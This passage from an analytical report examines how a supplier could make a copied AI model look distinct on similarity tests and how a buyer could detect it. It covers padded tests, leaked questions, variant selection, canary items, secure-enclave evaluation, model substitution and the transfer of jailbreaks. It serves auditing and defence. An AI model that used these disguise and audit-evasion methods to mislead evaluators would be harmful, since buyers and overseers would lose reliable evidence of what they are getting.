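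Personas can therefore sound like different people without making the mistakes those people would make. This finding applies most directly to simulations of human behaviour, where the missing errors are a defect. A panel of AI reviewers doesn't need members that are careless on purpose, and these questions were too easy to show how Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors vary. Still, a buyer shouldn't treat varied personality scores as evidence of varied errors.

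The same caution applies to varied opinions, which are easy to produce. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, put 100 open-ended questions to seven models and measured how much the opinions differed in meaning. A one-sentence role, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", produced most of the increase in variety on most of the models. Adding a name, age, race and location didn't reliably help, and on some models it reduced the variety. The one-sentence role worked 2.5 times as well as the best of several simple alternatives, including a higher temperature and an instruction to consider diverse perspectives.

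One-line prompts that vary a model's opinions are useful for brainstorming or simulating a focus group. But a supplier could use the same prompts to make a copy of a model look different on any metric that compares the meaning of open-ended answers. Yao's results give no reason to expect the copy's factual errors to change as much.

### Detecting a copied prompt and detecting a shared model

Developers who sell products built on other companies' models often depend on their own system prompts, which rivals can extract and reuse. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt's owner could detect such reuse from a suspect product's answers alone. They collected 288,000 responses from four models on eight sets of questions. For each set, they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrased copy and an unrelated prompt for another task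 in the same field.

The method works as follows:

1. The owner sends the same questions to the original product and the suspect, and converts the answers into embeddings.
2. The owner also collects answers produced with an unrelated prompt.
3. For each question, the owner calculates

gap = similarity(original, suspect) − similarity(original, unrelated)

A positive gap suggests a copied prompt. Subtracting the second term matters because any two sensible answers to a factual question will be alike. In one test, a copy had an average similarity of 0.937 to the original, but that score is not conclusive on its own because the unrelated prompt scored about 0.846.

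Chen and colleagues report an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer from a copy scores higher than one from an unrelated prompt. Guessing would give 0.5. The average AUC was 0.876 when the original and the suspect used the same model, and 0.725 when they used different ones. Combining many questions makes the verdict more reliable, and 25 were usually enough.

The method still worked when the prompt was thoroughly paraphrased, but a change of style sometimes made it fail. On a task with short, structured answers, adding a one-sentence instruction to use a formal academic tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, barely better than guessing. The same instruction made almost no difference on a test of general knowledge.

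This method looks for a stolen prompt, which may be running on a different model, whereas a buyer looking for a disguised model needs to find the same model under a different prompt. In the same-model tests, the original prompt and the unrelated one ran on the same model, and the correct verdict was that nobody had copied anything. If a supplier put a new prompt around the buyer's existing model, the method should therefore find no copying, even though the two products might share nearly all their errors. It could also flag two different models that use the same prompt but fail on different questions.

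To find a shared model, the buyer needs a pattern that persists when the prompt changes. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) looked for one by having nine models, each playing five personas, produce ranked lists of ideas for 100 open-ended prompts. They grouped similar ideas and recorded which ones each combination of model and persona favoured. They then used a simple classifier to try to identify the source of each set of ideas.

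The classifier identified the correct model 87.7% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 69.4% for Gemini 3 Flash to 98.8% for GPT-4.1. Personas were much harder to identify. Even when the classifier compared only sets from the same model, it identified the correct persona 32.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Personas of this kind therefore do little to hide which model is in use, at least when the buyer already has samples from every candidate model. Zhang and colleagues' fingerprint tests of unofficial resellers relied on the same general principle. But Wigler and Tsfasman's personas were not designed to hide anything, and the nine models were all distinct products. A supplier trying to hide a copy could write a prompt to suppress the ideas the model produces most often, or also retrain the copy slightly.

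Knowing which model each product uses doesn't tell a buyer how often the two will fail together, either. The skeptic and the advocate in Ji's panel shared the same weights, yet their errors had a low correlation on some datasets. A buyer can run its own model with several different prompts and measure how much each similarity score falls. If the supplier's product scores no lower than those prompted copies, the score gives the buyer no reason to believe the product uses a different model.

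## Disagreement placed on easy questions

Most similarity scores are averages over a whole test, so two models can get a low score by differing on questions that most models answer correctly, even if they both fail every hard one. A supplier could lower the score deliberately by planting mistakes in a copy of a model. A buyer could also lower it accidentally by adding easy questions to the test.

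Shared errors tend to cluster on hard questions. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) found this pattern when it compared models' answers in English with their answers to the same questions in other languages. Matching answers were wrong only 2% of the time, but comparing answers could not reveal any of those errors.

### The same overlap with three different scores

Suppose models H and J take a test of 1,000 four-option questions. Both miss all 200 hard questions, and on each one they choose the same wrong option. Each also misses 40 of the 800 easy questions (5%), but they never miss the same easy question.

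1. Both are right on 720 questions and both are wrong on 200, so their observed agreement is 92%.
2. Each is 76% accurate, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24 = 63.5%.
3. Their error consistency is (0.92 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635) = 0.78.

If H and J get worse and each misses a separate 20% of the easy questions, their error consistency falls to 0.31. If the models stay the same but the buyer pads the test to 8,000 easy questions, it falls to 0.28. In both cases, the models still give the same wrong answers to the same 200 hard questions.

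| | Original test | Careless models | Padded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 800 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Easy questions each model misses | 40 | 160 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 64% | 93% |
| Raw disagreement | 8% | 32% | 10% |
| Error consistency | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CAPA | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Joint failure, whole test | 71% | 38% | 20% |
| Joint failure, hard questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
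| Error agreement | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Error agreement stays at 100% because the models are never both wrong on an easy question. If their easy errors were random, they would both miss about 20 of the 8,000 easy questions in the padded test and choose the same wrong option on about seven of those. Error agreement would be 94%, or 91% for the careless models. That would still be a clear warning, but error agreement doesn't measure how many questions the models miss together.

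Requiring a minimum accuracy would help against carelessness, which lowers each model's accuracy by 12 percentage points, but not against padding, which raises both models' measured accuracy. Padding with 72,000 easy questions would make their error consistency exactly 0.

Padding lowers error consistency only if the models make separate errors on the added questions. If both models got all 7,200 extra questions right, their error consistency would rise slightly, to 0.83. Chen found a higher average error correlation among 15 models on a mix of largely solved benchmarks (0.46) than on a harder test (0.38), although all 15 failed together on about 3% of the questions in each. A supplier who wants a lower score therefore needs questions that most models answer correctly but its own model gets wrong.

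### Why correcting for chance does not help

Goel and colleagues describe an independent model, for the purpose of error consistency, as one that is correct on "a uniform random subset" of the questions. In other words, the correction treats every question as equally likely to be missed. For two models with the same accuracy, the formula can be rewritten as

error consistency = (shared errors − expected shared errors) / (errors per model − expected shared errors)

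On the original test, the score is (200 − 57.6) / (240 − 57.6) = 0.78. Carelessness raises the expected number of shared errors to 129.6, so more of the shared failures on hard questions count as coincidences, even though the extra errors are on easy ones. Padding lowers the expected number to 43.9 but raises each model's errors to 600, so the 200 shared errors become a smaller part of the total. A null model that accounted for difficulty could lower the score further, because it would predict that both models miss the hard questions.

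A different correction works better when a supplier degrades only one of the models. Suppose H still misses 40 easy questions, but the supplier alters J so that it misses a separate 160. Their error consistency falls from 0.78 to 0.53, although J corrects the same 40 of H's errors as before. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, divides the correlation between two models' results by the highest value their accuracies allow. This gives

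adjusted correlation = 1 − rescues / [q(1 − p)]

where p is the accuracy of the stronger model, q is the accuracy of the weaker one, and rescues are the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right. For H and the altered J, the result is 1 − 0.04 / (0.64 × 0.24) = 0.74, barely below the original 0.78.

Ali tested the measure on pairs drawn from ten open-weight models. The ordinary correlation explained at most 9% of the variation in how much a weighted vote improved on the stronger model. The adjusted correlation explained 67% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. But the adjustment doesn't correct for padding. H and J have equal accuracy on the padded test, so their score stays at 0.28.

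### Training networks to disagree

Researchers met a version of this problem in neural network ensembles before they built panels of language models. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained for the same task. Many researchers rewarded disagreement during training to try to make the networks' errors differ.

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers with various rewards or penalties for disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 small-network ensembles. Among 134 large-network ensembles, it harmed 61% and made no significant difference to 29%. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the strongest reward lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. Penalising disagreement improved or did not harm 74% of the large-network ensembles.

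The explanation lies in where the new disagreement appeared. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the images on which the reward produced the most disagreement. When every member is confident and correct, the members can differ more only if at least one becomes less confident or makes a mistake. Adding disagreement only where it was needed would have required knowing in advance which predictions would be wrong.

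Small ensembles also disagreed more on images they would have classified correctly, but they made more errors and were less confident, so there were more predictions that disagreement could improve. Large networks could also benefit from disagreement when they predicted a number instead of a category, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. The harm was also smaller when training discouraged near-certain predictions.

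Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that disagreement can grow without changing the ensemble's answer at all. For forecasts scored by squared error, an old identity states that

error of the average = average error of the members − disagreement

Suppose two models give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 to an event that then happens. Their average is 0.7, and the identity gives its squared error as 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, which is the members' average squared error minus their disagreement. If the forecasts move apart to 0.5 and 0.9, the average is still 0.7, and the identity gives 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09. Disagreement has quadrupled, but only because the members' average error has risen.

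Jeffares and colleagues call this "learner collusion". It emerged when they trained the members of an ensemble together to minimise the error of their average prediction. In tests on numerical predictions, removing each member's constant tendency to guess too high or too low typically eliminated about half of the resulting diversity. On ImageNet, an ensemble of five networks trained together was 62.7% accurate, compared with 68.1% for five trained separately.

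*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses the same identity to present disagreement more favourably, arguing that an averaged forecast beats its average member exactly to the extent that the members disagree. This is correct, but the lead over the average member can grow without the averaged forecast becoming more accurate. In the example, the lead grows from 0.01 to 0.04 while the averaged forecast stays the same.

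Majority votes can mislead in the same way. Suppose three models all miss the 200 hard questions and each misses a separate 5% of the 800 easy ones. The vote corrects every easy error, so it scores 80%, four points more than any single model. If each model instead misses a separate 20% of the easy questions, the vote still scores 80%, but its lead grows to 16 points because each model now scores only 64%.

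### What newer studies add

Studies since 2025 mostly support the warning. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) trained image generators to differ from one another, which increased their diversity without improving the ensemble. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) found that choosing language models for diversity failed on MMLU-Pro because it brought in weaker models, which made the combined answer worse.

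In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) examined every possible panel of three from pools of 20 to 30 language models. On all three benchmarks, panels whose members disagreed more tended to do worse relative to their best member, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.69, mainly because of differences in accuracy. Another diversity measure, the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the panel's average error rate, so ranking panels by that measure would mostly rank them by how inaccurate their members are.

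On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, disagreement had a modest positive correlation with the gain from voting (0.29 and 0.25) when Kim held the members' best and average accuracy constant. On the third benchmark, which asks free-form questions about documents, the correlation was −0.13 and could have been due to chance. Disagreement between equally good models may therefore be useful, at least on some tasks, and Kim recommends comparing candidates of similar accuracy.

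Training for diversity may also work if it changes the right errors. Kim cites D-FUSEr, a method that improved majority votes by changing the distribution of the models' errors. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) says that explicit training for diversity can help, but that its value for large models is debated. The finding that new disagreement falls mostly on correct answers comes from image classifiers, and it may not hold for every method used with language models.

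### Scores by difficulty

A buyer can expose the problem by dividing the test into difficulty bands and reporting each one separately, but the choice of metric still matters. H and J miss every question in the hard band, so their error consistency is undefined there. In the easy band it is −0.05. Neither result shows the shared failures. CAPA is 1 in the hard band because the models always choose the same wrong option. The plainest report is a count of the questions both models missed, which is 200 of 200 in the hard band and none in the easy band.

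Results can vary this much between parts of a real test. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) reports that two models disagreed on 14.2% of items overall, but on 4.1% for one type of task and 26.8% for a more abstract one. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested six models on Bazi, a Chinese system of fortune-telling. All six failed on 4.6% of the theory questions and 13.2% of the questions about particular cases. The combined figure of 8.2% would change if the test had a different proportion of case questions.

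Separate bands also allow a buyer to estimate joint failures for a different mix of work:

joint failures in use = hard share × joint failure rate on hard questions + easy share × joint failure rate on easy questions

Each rate here is a share of all the questions in the band. H and J fail together on 100% of the hard questions and none of the easy ones, so they would fail together on 20% of the buyer's tasks if a fifth of those tasks were hard, but on only 2% if a fiftieth were.

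### Weights for severity

Some errors do more harm than others, so a buyer may also want to weight each error by the harm it would do. On the padded test, H makes 600 errors, and J answers 400 of those questions (67%) correctly. If an error on a hard question does 50 times as much harm as one on an easy question, H's 200 hard errors and 400 easy ones do 200 × 50 + 400 = 10,400 units of harm. J could prevent at most 400 of those units, or about 4%.

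A question's difficulty is a poor measure of how severe a mistake on it would be. Misplacing a decimal point in a drug dose, for example, is easy to avoid but dangerous. *MSQA* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge, describes its hard questions as stress tests, not as claims about "frequency or practical importance". The buyer therefore needs to base severity weights on the consequences of a mistake, without looking at which questions the models missed.

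The right weights also depend on the metric's purpose. Kuai and colleagues' index gives more weight to easy questions, which suits a search for hidden connections between models. The same weights could understate the harm if the worst failures are on hard questions.

### Who decides which questions are hard

Difficulty bands are circular if they depend on the answers of the models being compared. If the buyer labels a question hard whenever H and J both miss it, their joint failure rate in the hard band will be 100% by definition. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) avoids part of this problem by basing difficulty only on the answers of models other than the one under test. The study had only four models, and a question counted as hard only if the other three all missed it. To compare a pair, a buyer should leave both models out of the difficulty rating, as Kuai and colleagues did,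 and preferably any others from the same supplier.

The remaining models also need to be varied. *RankLLM* (2026) compared difficulty estimates with the judgments of 20 people. Estimates from models of many sizes matched the human consensus 90% of the time, while estimates from groups of similar-sized models matched it only 39% to 64%. A supplier who could choose the reference models could therefore move questions between difficulty bands.

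Asking models to rate difficulty directly is less reliable. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated almost every item as easy, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the actual error rate (0.18 to 0.31). *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of the difficulty of exam questions agreed more with one another than with the actual difficulty for students.

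Human ratings of difficulty may not identify the questions that are hard for models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of automated marking of short answers, found that the questions people marked inconsistently were not reliably the ones that models marked badly. If questions are sorted by how hard people find them, many of the models' shared failures could fall in the easy band, and a report on the hard band alone would miss them. A buyer who isn't sure which estimate of difficulty to trust can report the results under both.

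### When easy questions are the right test

Disagreement on easy questions is valuable if the failures that matter are careless slips. Suppose a company uses H to copy figures from invoices, and the work has the same mix of easy and hard items as the padded test. Two-thirds of H's errors are slips that J does not make, so a second model is useful and the low similarity score describes the pair fairly. J's answers would differ from H's on 800 of the 8,200 items. A person who checked those 800 would find 400 errors by H but would miss the 200 errors that both models make.

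For this company, a test made up only of hard questions would mislead in the other direction by making J look useless. This is a practical risk because benchmark designers now filter or rebuild tests around the questions that remain hard for models, as *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* notes.

Slips that a supplier plants in J have no such value, since they only give H's user more disagreements to check.

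### Fixing the mix in advance

A buyer can rule out padding by deciding how many questions each band will contain before any supplier submits a model. The mix should follow the work the models will do, but include enough hard questions to measure how often the models fail together on them. If hard questions are rare in practice, the buyer can reweight the results to match. Jo and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to check that their questions cover the range of skills the benchmark is meant to test.

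Fixing the mix of easy and hard questions does not stop a supplier from planting errors on the easy ones, so each difficulty band needs its own accuracy floor. If J must get 95% of the 800 easy questions right and shares all 200 of H's hard failures, its error consistency with H cannot fall below 0.78. With only a 64% floor for the whole test, the supplier could lower that score to 0.53.

The mix of easy and hard questions can also change after the test, if the buyer discards questions for which a model gave no readable answer. Kim's main analysis used only questions that every model had answered readably, and these were easier than the rest. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 19 percentage points higher on the questions Kim kept than on the others. Kim reports this and checks its effect, but a supplier could exploit the same rule. If J gave unreadable answers to 180 of the 200 hard questions and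 the buyer dropped them, 20 hard and 800 easy questions would remain. Those are the proportions of the padded test, so the error consistency would again be 0.28. The buyer can prevent this by counting any question without a readable answer as wrong.

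## Whether hidden and adversarial tests resist gaming

A buyer who fixes the mix of questions in advance also has to keep them secret, because a supplier who knows the questions can prepare an answer to each one. Held-out probes, which are questions that suppliers have not seen, protect a similarity score against some kinds of gaming, but a disguise that affects every answer works just as well on new questions.

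### What a leaked test is worth

Suppose a supplier obtains the answers to a 1,000-question test and trains a copy of model A until it has memorised the answers to half of the 300 questions A misses. The copy's accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, and its error consistency with A falls from 1 to 0.58. It corrects 150 of A's errors, twice as many as the genuinely different model D.

Counting the errors that a second model corrects would expose planted mistakes and most random guessing. It can't expose memorised answers, because a copy of A that has memorised them does correct A's errors on this test. The copy would still make all of A's mistakes on new questions, but a buyer can find that out only by testing it on some.

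Companies sometimes fix only what a tester checks. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public ad library, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators' searches then returned fewer scams, although Meta had not introduced systematic filtering.

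### Trying many variants

A supplier that knows none of the questions can also benefit from luck by testing many variants of a model and submitting the one with the best score. With 400 questions, the confidence interval that Klein and colleagues found for error consistency implies a standard error of about 0.05.

Suppose a supplier has 100 variants, all with a true error consistency of 0.60 with A. If their measurement errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too low:

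0.60 − 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.475

The chosen variant appears 0.125 less similar to A than it is. This gap would be about 0.08 with ten variants and about 0.16 with 1,000. On a fresh test, the chosen variant's expected score is 0.60 again, because the chance variation that lowered its first score does not repeat.

The real advantage is probably smaller. Variants of one model share many answers, so their scores on the same test tend to be too high or too low together. If their measurement errors have a correlation of 0.75, the advantage from 100 variants halves to about 0.06.

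A fresh test removes this advantage only if the supplier gets one attempt. If suppliers can resubmit and see their score each time, they can pick versions that score well by luck on the hidden test too, even if they never see its questions.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and the site allowed some companies to publish only their preferred result. To see how much luck mattered, researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between them. The paper recommends publishing every score and limiting how many variants a company can test at once. Both rules would also suit a similarity test, although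 Arena scores measure popularity.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Chou and colleagues distinguish two ways of getting a desired result from a model. Hard manipulation means editing the model's parameters directly, as in the experiment on reversing individual decisions described in the first section. Soft manipulation means training many reasonable models and keeping the one that gives the desired result.

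To test soft manipulation, researchers trained more than 2,000 models on each of four datasets. They measured the share of people for whom at least one model reversed the original decision while staying within 1% of the best ordinary model's error. The share was 4.6% for income, 12.8% and 48.5% for two credit datasets, and 38.4% for rearrest. Requiring the models to pass four more checks of accuracy, calibration and fairness lowered these figures to between 3.4% and 35.0%, so the extra checks helped but still left plenty of room to choose a model that reversed a decision.

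Chou and colleagues also list the evidence that would expose each method. Each row of the table adds to the evidence in the rows above it.

| What the auditor receives | Edited parameters | Choice among many models |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Not caught | Not caught |
| Permission to query the model | Not caught | Not caught |
| Training data and code | Caught | Not caught |
| A search plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

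Disclosing code and data doesn't reveal that a developer chose among several models, because the disclosed code really does produce the chosen model. The developer leaves out the list of rejected models. The table is based on reasoning, not trial audits, and assumes that developers don't lie outright. Chou and colleagues found no requirement for advance registration in 54 laws, guidance documents and standards.

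The study mostly concerns decisions about individuals, made by small models that are cheap to train. Training thousands of versions of a language model would cost a supplier more, and the supplier would need to change an average over many questions instead of one decision. But producing variants by changing prompts or settings costs little, and the remedy is still for the supplier to state in advance how many variants it will try and how it will choose among them.

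Searching for a dissimilar model can be legitimate. If a supplier trains 20 versions and one of them really makes different mistakes from A, the buyer should want that version. A fresh test would distinguish it from a version that looked different only by chance.

### Canary items

A supplier might also change its answers only while the test is running. Godinot and colleagues address this problem in audits of fairness, where a company could alter a few decisions to hide unequal treatment of two groups. Their auditor adds canaries, which are test items with answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from querying the company's public service. If the company gives a different answer during the audit, the auditor has caught the change. The probability of catching at least one is

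P(detection) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

where n is the number of items in the test, m is the number of answers the company changes, k is the number of canaries, and q is the probability that the company fails to recognise a canary.

Suppose a company changes 100 of 1,000 answers, and the auditor has 50 canaries, each with a 50% chance of going unrecognised:

1. Each canary has a 0.5 × 100 / 1,000 = 5% chance of exposing the company.
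2. The chance that all 50 fail to do so is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.
3. The auditor therefore detects the manipulation about 92% of the time.

With only 10 canaries, the figure would be 40%. If the company recognised every canary, it would be zero.

Canaries may work better in similarity tests than in fairness audits, because disguising a copy takes many more changed answers than hiding a gap between two groups. In one of Godinot and colleagues' examples, changing two answers out of 400 hides a gap of one percentage point. The copy that guesses on a fifth of the questions changes about 15% of its answers and still looks fairly similar to the original. If a supplier switched the guessing on only for the test, the same 50 canaries would detect it about 98% of the time.

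Godinot and colleagues' main proposal is to hide from the company which of its answers the auditor reads. The company answers a large set of questions, and the auditor reads a sample through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents a database's owner from learning which entries someone looks up. Cheating then takes more work, because the company has to falsify answers across the whole set. On data about rearrest, hiding half of the gap between racial groups took 156 changed answers instead of 39, which raised the calculated chance of detection with 50 canaries from 68% to 90%. On a hate-speech dataset with one very small group, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

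Canaries can help a buyer of language models confirm that the product under test is the one on sale. They can't expose a copy that is always disguised, because it gives the same altered answers before and during the test. The formula also assumes that an honest company's model never changes its answers. Many language models vary their answers, so a buyer would have to ask each canary question several times and check whether the usual answer changes.

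Access to a model's internals may make altered answers easier to detect. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated developers who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to internal layers was decisive for detecting this, while more queries and computing power mattered more for estimating a fairness gap. Both tests used small classifiers, so the results may not extend to language models.

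A supplier could also pass the test honestly and switch models later. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a switch is harder to detect mid-conversation because the new model adopts the style of the old one. When DeepSeek replaced Claude Sonnet, a text classifier's detection score fell from 0.97 to 0.72. Tian's alternative test gives the claimed model the same conversation and checks whether the suspect reply is an outlier among its answers. It detected 81% of substitutions after four replies, with a false alarm rate of 5.6%.

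### Keeping probes secret

Held-out probes don't stay secret for long. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing a model through its owner's usual interface reveals the questions to the owner in plain text. Its solution is to run the test in a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts a program's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The evaluator loads the questions, the developer loads the model, and both check a signed record of the software before it runs. Only the agreed results leave the enclave.

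A pilot tested this with Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The protection fails if the cloud company and the chip maker collude. Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators were relying on the chip makers for protection. For a similarity test, a buyer could also load model A's answers and have the software release only the counts of shared and separate errors.

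Published tests can lose their value entirely. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that one base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, could reproduce 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with reference solutions that were not in its input, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Models also seem to learn grading rules meant to stay hidden from them. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated requirements that appeared in the hidden tests but not in its instructions, while the earlier Kimi-K3 did so on one. An automated judge counted these cases, so some may be lucky guesses.

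Keeping a question secret also gives less protection against gaming if suppliers can train on questions that closely resemble it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* compared versions of a model trained with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on a related test when trained with none of this data, and 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mix. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve.

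Altering familiar tasks can show how much a model depends on preparation. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of a set of programming tasks but only 68.0% after their requirements or starting code were changed, though the altered tasks may also be harder. A buyer could likewise compare a model's similarity to A on original and altered questions. If the model looks different from A on the originals but much more like A on the altered ones, the supplier may have prepared for the originals.

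Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes a trade-off between open benchmarks, which prioritize transparency and reuse, and closed ones, which prioritize secrecy.

Software is easier to test with fresh probes, since a buyer can run two programs on new inputs and see where each fails. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study of 12 models and 224 programming problems in which programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent programs.

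### Disguises that work on unseen questions

Held-out probes stop a supplier from memorising answers or altering particular ones. They are much less effective against the four main sources of false difference:

| Source | Does it work on unseen questions? |
|---|---|
| Random answers | Yes. A copy that guesses on a fifth of all questions has the same expected similarity score on any test of the same kind. |
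| Rewording | Yes. The copy can rephrase its answer to any question. |
| Prompt wrappers | Yes. The same instructions accompany every question. |
| Easy questions | Partly. The supplier can't pad a test the buyer controls or choose particular questions to miss, but it can make the copy err whenever a question looks easy. |

A buyer therefore needs both a secret test and a metric that these disguises can't distort. When the test is secret, the supplier can no longer use memorised answers to raise the number of A's errors that the other model corrects, so that count is more trustworthy.

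### Looking for shared weaknesses

That count is less reliable for strong models, because they make few errors. An adversarial probe is an input deliberately designed or altered to make a model fail. A buyer can search for many inputs that make A fail and then try them on the other model. If that model also fails, the attack has transferred.

Starting from A's failures also limits the effect of random answers. On four-option questions that A always gets wrong, a copy of A that answers a fifth of them at random would still get 95% wrong.

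Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turned this idea into a similarity score for image classifiers. They took images that both models classified correctly, altered them slightly to fool one model, and checked whether they also fooled the other. They did this in both directions:

similarity = log(average percentage of altered images that fool the other model)

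The score is log 100, or about 4.6, if every altered image fools both networks. The comparison covered 69 networks of similar accuracy. Different architectures had an average score of 2.73, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 15%. ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting point scored 4.23, or about 69%, so retraining the same design from a new starting point added little diversity. Using different training methods lowered the score to 3.27, or about 26%.

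The score was also correlated with the reduction in error from combining two networks (−0.32 across 2,346 pairs), so less similar pairs tended to gain more. Groups of five networks from different clusters cut the average member's error by 14.11%, compared with 12.58% for groups from a single cluster and 14.01% for random groups. The score was therefore useful for avoiding near-duplicates, but using it was barely better than choosing at random from a varied pool.

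### Transfer between language models

Studies of language models mostly test whether jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safety training, transfer to other models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open-weight models. Pairs with very similar internal representations never showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Training one model on another's harmless answers made their representations more alike and increased transfer, which suggests that imitation can spread weaknesses that don't appear in the training examples.

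*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) extends the idea to pools of models, where the question is how many distinct attacks it takes to defeat them all. If one attack is enough, adding more models of the same kind gives little protection.

Attack transfer is a less reliable guide to a model's origin. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) mapped the kinds of input on which five models failed and measured the overlap for each pair, on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest overlap, 0.69, was between Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which come from different companies. The lowest, 0.48, was between two of Anthropic's Claude models. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that transfer between related models generally rose with internal similarity, but attacks developed on Mistral rarely worked on its relative Hermes-2, even though the two were very similar internally.

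Some inputs also defeat nearly every model, just as some questions are hard for everyone. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers selected the 10% of prompts that one model was most vulnerable to, then divided a second model's average vulnerability to those prompts by the first model's. The ratio averaged 0.931 for pairs trained on the same data recipe and 0.918 for pairs trained on different recipes. The ranges overlapped, so the ratio would hardly help a buyer tell the two kinds of pair apart.

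### When a probe does not transfer

Low transfer may only mean that the probe was weak. If an input makes model A fail on 30% of attempts, it will also make an exact copy of A fail on about 30%, and a buyer who expected 100% would wrongly conclude that the models differ. The right comparison is A's own failure rate on repeated attempts.

A buyer who tries many inputs once and keeps those on which A failed can make the same mistake, because A will have been merely unlucky on some of them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* avoids this by choosing prompts with half of a model's samples and measuring its vulnerability with the other half. Hwang and colleagues warn that their score also assumes a strong enough attack, which may not hold for a model trained to resist attacks. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*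 (2025) notes that researchers still need consistent and fair ways to compare how well attacks transfer.

A supplier can exploit these weaknesses with a filter that blocks unusual inputs. Suppose A fails on 200 probes and an unfiltered copy of A fails on all of them. If a filter makes the copy refuse 180, the measured transfer rate falls to 10%, although the fault is unchanged and may reappear when someone words a request differently. The buyer should report refusals separately, because the copy still failed on all 20 probes that got past the filter.

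The filter may still have some value to a buyer worried about those attacks, but resistance to attacks is a poor guide to ordinary mistakes. *AnchorRep* proposes a defence that reduces the transfer of attacks by pushing a model's internal representations away from those of other models. A supplier could use such a defence to make a copy look different on an adversarial test, but there is no obvious reason it would correct the copy's errors about law or medicine.

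Adversarial probes are more promising for detecting whether one model derives from another. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) used prompts designed to reveal a base model's distinctive word preferences. In tests on five base models and about 700 suspect models, the method identified most derived models, even after further training, with almost no false alarms. It requires querying the suspect model repeatedly with hundreds of prompts. A supplier could refuse that access, but a buyer can make it a condition of the sale.
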